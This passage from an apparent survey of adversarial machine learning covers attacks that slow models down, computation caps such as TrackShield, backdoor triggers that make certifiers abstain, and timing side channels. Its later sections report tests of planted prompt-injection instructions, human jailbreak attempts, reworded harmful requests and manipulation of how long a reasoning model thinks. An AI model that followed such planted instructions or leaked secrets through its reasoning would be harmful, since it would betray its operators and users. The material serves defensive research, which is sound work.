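Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, therefore placed the cap inside the tracker. ByteTrack, the tracker they used, matches tracks with boxes in three stages. Before each stage, TrackShield limits both the tracks and the boxes that may take part, based on the 99th percentile of the numbers seen in normal operation. For one street scene, the limits were 24 tracks and 20 boxes in the first stage, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore never compares more than

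24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 pairs

in one frame. A separate monitor watches for unusual growth in the number of tracks. When the growth persists, it deletes tracks that look suspicious, such as very new ones.

The table shows the effect on the SlowTrack attack. A frame misses its deadline if the whole system takes more than 50 milliseconds.

| Situation | Average tracking time | Missed deadlines |
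|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, caps and monitor | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The caps account for most of the reduction in time, but without the monitor the system still missed most deadlines. Excluded tracks stay in memory, and the tracker still has to predict and update them. The full defence reduced tracking time by a factor of 23 to 27 in all six scenes where the attack worked.

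A second experiment tested the caps on another tracker, BoT-SORT, which also compares the appearance of objects. It analyses every box before the caps apply, so they come too late to reduce that work. Under attack, the caps cut its tracking time from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds per frame, and the appearance analysis took about 10.85 of the remaining seconds.

The attacks in these experiments targeted the undefended system. An adaptive attacker couldn't exceed 564 pairs, because that limit holds for any input, but might evade the monitor or add work in an uncapped stage.

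### Why a cap can't fix a wrong answer

A cap on computation doesn't change the model's weights or scores, so it doesn't correct a wrong prediction. If an attack makes the first exit of a multi-exit network confident in a wrong class, the network stops there and uses less computation than any sensible cap would allow. An ordinary classifier performs the same number of operations on every picture, so there is no extra computation for a cap to prevent.

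TrackShield's output was on time but nearly useless. Under attack, the undefended tracker missed 8,263 of the test scene's 12,075 correct boxes and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield, the tracker reported almost no false boxes but missed 12,047 of the correct ones. In its strictest mode, the monitor deletes every new track, including those of real objects. Gu and colleagues argue that a prompt bad result is still better than a late one, because other parts of the vehicle can notice the problem and react. That is reasonable if the vehicle has such a fallback.

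Caps can also reduce accuracy on legitimate inputs. At its default setting, TrackShield took only about one point off a standard tracking score of 57.57, but the score fell to 17.43 when the monitor was too sensitive. In another case from the survey, a cap that almost cancelled the TrackFlood attack let through only 42% of one detector's ordinary boxes.

GateDrain tested limits on how many pictures the cloud accepts, using a simulation based on measured running times. Limiting each sender worked against a few busy attackers but failed when they spread the same traffic over 250 accounts. Combining those limits with priority for logged-in users and an overall limit on everyone else cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. The combination also rejected 52.1% of the pictures from honest users without a login. For those pictures, users received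 the small device's answer instead, and the estimated accuracy for all honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

Separate caps also do not limit the system as a whole. An attacker can stay just below the cap at every stage, or make an AI agent repeat a permitted step many times. The survey describes tests on a system of several linked models. With limited buffers and similar measures, the system either processed data very slowly or discarded 96.7% of it.

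### The defences compared

The table shows the results for accuracy and cost side by side. "Untested" means the researchers did not run the test, and a dash means the studies and survey cited here give no figure.

| Defence | Against wrong answers | Against extra cost | Adaptive cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, multi-exit image network | Accuracy of 23–38% under PGD attacks, up from 10–29% | Efficacy of 0.33 under attack, up from 0.01 | Partly withstood |
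| DeepSloth training, same network | Accuracy of 14–38% under PGD attacks | Efficacy of 0.44 under attack | Partly withstood |
| Adversarial training, PABEE with six agreeing exits | Accuracy of 5–8% under TextFooler | Almost no early exits left to attack | No further slowdown |
| Training on random word changes, multi-exit BERT | – | Normal exit layer restored | – |
| Training on phantom boxes, object detector | – | 43 frames per second, up from 13 | – |
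| Randomised smoothing | Proven within a radius | – | – |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT | Accuracy up by 12–24 points | Exits 2.5–4 layers earlier | Untested |
| DefQ | – | At least 85% early exits | Untested |
| Diffusion purification | Fails against adaptive attacks on classifiers | Normal number of boxes restored | Untested |
| Twelve simple cleaning methods | – | Some benefit if the attacker ignores them | All failed |
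| Limit on output tokens | None | Firm limit on tokens written | Limit holds by design |
| TrackShield | Nearly all real objects missed | Tracking time cut from 139.90 to 6.27 ms | Untested, but the limit on pairs holds by design |

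## Can protecting accuracy make a model easier to slow down, or the reverse?

A defence against wrong answers makes a system easier to slow down if an attacker can trigger the defence's extra work. Conversely, limiting computation to prevent slowdowns can cause errors. A running time that varies with the input can also help an attacker find perturbations that cause misclassification. Good design removes some of these conflicts but only reduces others.

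### Extra work on every input

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It may need to run the classifier 1,000 times for each picture, but an attacker can't raise that number, because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

Smoothing makes the service easier to overload with ordinary requests. Hardware that classifies 10,000 pictures per second without smoothing can handle only 10 per second with it, so an attacker can use up all its capacity by sending 10 pictures per second. The operator can at least plan for this, because the amount of computation depends only on the number of pictures.

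Ending the vote early to save computation could again let an attacker control how much computation the system uses. Suppose the system stops voting as soon as one label has a clear lead, and most pictures then need only 50 copies. An attacker could perturb a picture until the vote is close, which would force the system to classify all 1,000 copies, 20 times the usual number.

### Certifiers that abstain

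A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a model's answer to a given input. If it finds no proof, the model abstains and the system uses a fallback, such as a slower program or a person. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that an attacker can trigger this fallback.

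The attacked certifiers estimate the lowest and highest score that each class could reach within the perturbation budget. The proof succeeds if the winning class's lowest score is above every other class's highest. For example, if the winner scores between 4 and 9 and its only rival between 1 and 3, the answer is safe. If the rival could reach 5, the model abstains. These ranges are cautious estimates, so a model sometimes abstains even when no perturbation within the budget could change its answer.

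If a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains, the average cost of an input is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

The attacker tries to make the robustness proof fail more often by planting a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, during training. Lorenz and colleagues used a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the picture as the trigger. They added the square to some pictures, gave them random labels and mixed them into the training data, increasing its size by 1%. The network couldn't learn a consistent answer for pictures with the square, so its class scores for them stayed close together and the proof failed.

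The table shows the share of test pictures that the certifier could still prove safe. Provable training widens the gap between the winning class's lowest score and the other classes' highest scores.

| Pictures and L∞ budget | Training method | Without the square | With the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.02 | Ordinary | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.02 | Adversarial | 91.5% | 15.7% |
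| Handwritten digits, 0.02 | Provable | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| German traffic signs, 0.005 | Ordinary | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| German traffic signs, 0.005 | Adversarial | 56.4% | 17.5% |
| German traffic signs, 0.005 | Provable | 82.2% | 40.8% |

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input. With provable training on digits, the model abstains on 2.8% of ordinary pictures, so the average time per picture is 1 + 0.028 × 1,000 = 29 times that of the model alone. If every picture had the square, the model would abstain on 66.2% of them and the average would rise to 663 times that of the model alone, about 23 times the average for ordinary pictures.

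An attacker who controls the whole training process can also keep the labels correct. In that version of the attack, the digit classifier was 98.6% accurate on pictures with the square, almost the same as on pictures without it. But at a budget of 0.05, the certifier proved 94.1% of ordinary pictures safe and none of those with the square.

The poisoned data didn't always slow the system down. With provable training and a budget of 0.05, the certifier still certified 93.6% of the pictures with the square as safe. But accuracy on such pictures averaged only 8.8% across the five budgets tested, so most of the certified answers were probably wrong.

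Defences designed for ordinary backdoors didn't solve the problem. Two detection methods missed the backdoor because they look for a trigger that favours one class. Removing the least active 75% of the units in one layer and retraining raised the share of triggered digits that could be certified to only 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for digits without the trigger.

Small perturbations could in principle have a similar effect without a backdoor, although Lorenz and colleagues didn't test this. With randomised smoothing, a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can reduce the certified radius from R to as little as R − ‖δ‖. Suppose a system answers only if the radius is at least 0.5. A picture with a radius of 0.64 passes, but a perturbation of length 0.2 could reduce its radius to 0.44 and make the system abstain, even though its label hasn't changed. The picture would need a radius of at least 0.7 to rule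 this out.

If the system must abstain whenever the proof fails, the conflict is unavoidable for inputs without that extra margin. The designer can still choose the fallback that handles them. A simple, robust model takes little compute but makes more mistakes, while a human reviewer is accurate but slow. Lorenz and colleagues advise building a fallback that can handle the system's full load, since an attacker may divert almost every input to it. In their example, an app store's malware scanner passes uncertain cases to reviewers, and an attacker could flood them with harmless apps by hiding a trigger in a popular code library.

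### Longer reasoning as a defence

An operator can often choose how much effort a reasoning model spends before it answers. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether more reasoning protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against adversarial attacks. They didn't train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text that an attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. More reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in web pages to zero in most settings.

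Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

More reasoning helped much less when the rule was unclear. An automated attacker that reworded harmful requests as innocent-looking questions succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the rules rather than the model, since the rules may allow the model to answer the reworded question.

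Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in smaller open models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens, or by adding the word "Wait" if the model ended its reasoning sooner. When they raised that number from 100 to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that the model QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

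### When the attacker can read the reasoning

These results assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning contained something the attacker wanted, such as a secret key. By this measure, more reasoning made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness against planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% at 16,000.

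A longer text has more chances to contain a harmful token. If each token has at least a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, but adding tokens can't remove a secret the model has already written.

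The harm depends on the attacker's aim. A leaked key is harmful wherever it appears, but a planted instruction may do no damage if the model mentions it without following it. Hiding the reasoning removes much of the conflict but not all of it, because a model may call outside tools while it reasons, and attackers can sometimes trick it into revealing its hidden steps.

### Reasoning about altered pictures

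Zaremba and colleagues also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images. They gave it a list of class names and asked it to classify pictures from three sets:

- ImageNet-A, unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong;
- Attack-Bard, 200 pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255 in the L∞ norm, which other researchers had designed to fool Google's Bard;
- the same 200 pictures without the perturbations.

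Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. More reasoning generally improved accuracy on all three sets but didn't stop the attack. McDonald and colleagues report that its success rate on Attack-Bard fell only from 46% to 39%. The attack was also fairly weak, since nobody had designed the perturbations for o1-v or adjusted them to its reasoning.

In October 2025, McDonald and colleagues offered the explanation that extra computation helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the model's training data. A model already trained to withstand perturbations should therefore benefit most. They tested this on Attack-Bard with their three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA. Each table cell gives accuracy without written reasoning, then with it, on questions with 30 possible answers.

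| Adversarial training | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Image component only | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Every stage | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the evidence in this table is weak. The gains on attacked pictures were 6.5, 9.5 and 11 percentage points, and the first two differ by only six of the 200 pictures.

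McDonald and colleagues got clearer results from a white-box test in which they added text to the prompt that correctly described the object and told the model to trust the text over the picture. Repeating the description five times raised the average number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust version, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary one. The extra computation came from a longer prompt, though, so this isn't direct evidence about reasoning.

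Reasoning may not help an ordinary model because an attack can remove the relevant information before the reasoning begins. In one example, LLaVA described an attacked picture of a water bird as an abstract image of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saw only this description, chose the label "seashore" with or without extended reasoning.

### Tests on newer models

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether more reasoning helps defend against attacks. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that more reasoning reduced one attack's success rate to zero on GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 98.8% to 76.3% on Gemma 4 26B, and made some other models easier to attack. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) used Gemini, Claude and GPT models to detect malicious prompts, and all of them did better with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. That test allowed only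 short reasoning, so it is weak evidence about long reasoning.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome, refusal or compliance, unchanged for 70–97% of requests. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both kinds, and the fourth refused more often. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning.

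These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because reasoning has helped most when the prompt states a clear rule, such as an instruction to ignore certain text, and least when the model has to judge whether a request is harmful. In the second case, an operator may pay for a lot of reasoning that has little effect on safety.

### Too little reasoning or too much

Zaremba and colleagues warn that an attacker can manipulate how long a model reasons. The attacker may get the model to answer quickly, which saves computation but removes the protection that reasoning gives. This attack worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. An operator can watch for it because unusually short reasoning is easy to measure.

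An attacker may also draw the model into long reasoning that wastes computation and may not improve the answer. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of median length. Length may not have caused these failures, since a confusing input could cause both long reasoning and failure. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) found a similar limit in a model that an attacker had taught false ideas through its training data. Raising the budget from 512 to 2,048 tokens reduced the attack's success by 12%, but the false ideas returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

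Both problems arise because the model decides how long to reason. Forcing every answer to use the same number of reasoning tokens, as Wu and colleagues did, stops an attacker from changing the length. But easy questions then use as many tokens as hard ones, and an attacker can still fill the reasoning with irrelevant text. Letting the length vary up to a limit uses fewer tokens on average, but an attacker can still influence the length within that limit.

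### When a limit on work causes errors

The same experiments show that limiting how much a model reasons can weaken its defence against attacks that cause wrong answers. If an operator cut QwQ-32B's reasoning budget from 16,000 tokens to 100, the model would ignore only about 35% of planted instructions instead of 75%.

A lower limit on reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) notes that reasoning models often continue after finding the right answer and sometimes replace it with a wrong one. In one of Zaremba and colleagues' tests, very short reasoning protected the model, apparently because it reasoned too little to follow the attacker's instructions. Operators therefore need to test several limits on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

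Adjusting the limit to each question's difficulty saves computation but adds another source of error. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that such systems can misjudge difficulty and give hard questions too little computation. An attacker who could make a hard question look easy would have another way to cut the reasoning short.

Limiting how many boxes an object detector processes can make an attack meant to slow it down also cause it to miss objects. Suppose a detector proposes 60 boxes around real objects and an attack adds 19,000 phantom ones. If only 1,000 boxes may enter the step that removes duplicates, and real and phantom boxes are equally likely to be among them, about three real boxes get through. If the system keeps the most confident boxes and the phantoms are more confident, no real boxes get through. Without the limit, the detector would be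 slower but might still find the objects. Separate limits for each part of the picture would stop phantom boxes in the sky from displacing a pedestrian's box on the road, but wouldn't help if the phantoms surrounded the pedestrian.

A limit on a model's work causes no errors on legitimate inputs if they all need less work than it allows. But when some legitimate inputs, such as a photograph of a dense crowd, need as much work as an attack, a limit can't stop the attack without also reducing accuracy on those inputs. Gu and colleagues caution that limits on work reduce fairness as well as usefulness. A user whose documents are unusually long, for example, loses more than one who asks short questions.

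### Running time as a clue for accuracy attacks

Some services return only a label, because an attacker who also sees the probabilities needs far fewer queries. If the running time depends on the input, it can reveal part of what the service hides. Gu and colleagues treat this leak separately from cost attacks, because the attacker only has to measure the running time, not increase it.

Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021), in *Timing Black-Box Attacks*, demonstrated this on microcontrollers, the small chips inside many appliances and sensors. On one of these chips, the code for a ReLU unit took two processor cycles longer when the unit's output was positive than when it was zero. The network that read handwritten digits had 224 such units, so its running time could vary by about 448 cycles for this reason. Their attack works as follows:

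1. Raise one pixel by ε and measure the running time.
2. Lower the same pixel by ε instead and measure again.
3. Keep whichever change made the network slower.
4. Repeat for every pixel, then apply all the chosen changes together.

The slower version usually has more active units, and in the paper's simulations, activating more units made the correct label less probable. The attack therefore searches for extra running time to cause a wrong answer. On 1,000 digits, it needed an average perturbation of 0.16, compared with 0.35 for random noise. It took 4,704 queries to reach a perturbation of 0.15 in three steps, whereas the label-only attacks cited in the paper need at least 23,000.

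Random noise is a weak comparison, and the attack depends on measuring the timing of a simple chip very precisely. The leak is also easy to remove. Nakai and colleagues wrote versions of the activation functions that always take the same time and, after testing them, concluded that the variable timing had made the attack possible. This protection slows the model very little, since the difference is only two cycles per unit.

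Object detectors are harder to protect from the attack in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*. The attack infers hidden confidence scores from the time the detector spends removing duplicate boxes. The attacker magnifies the timing differences by repeating the object many times in one picture. On the detector YOLOv3, the correlation between the number of boxes and the running time was 0.83 for single objects and 0.90 for a 7-by-7 grid of copies. The correlation was only slightly lower when the researchers measured the time over a network connection.

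In each round, the attacker tries 20 noisy versions of the object and moves towards those that the detector processes fastest. On 280 pictures, this method needed much smaller perturbations than the same search guided only by whether the detector found the object.

Making every picture take the same time to process would stop the leak, but each would then take as long as the slowest, which could be minutes or even hours with this method of removing duplicates. Random delays help only if they are about as large as the differences they hide. The researchers therefore favour detectors that don't need to remove duplicates.

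Limiting the number of boxes that enter the step could also make equal timing more practical. The slowest picture would take much less time, so the system could delay every answer until that time had passed. The delay would hide the timing differences without extra computation. The limit would also restrict attacks that slow the system down, though it could still discard real objects.
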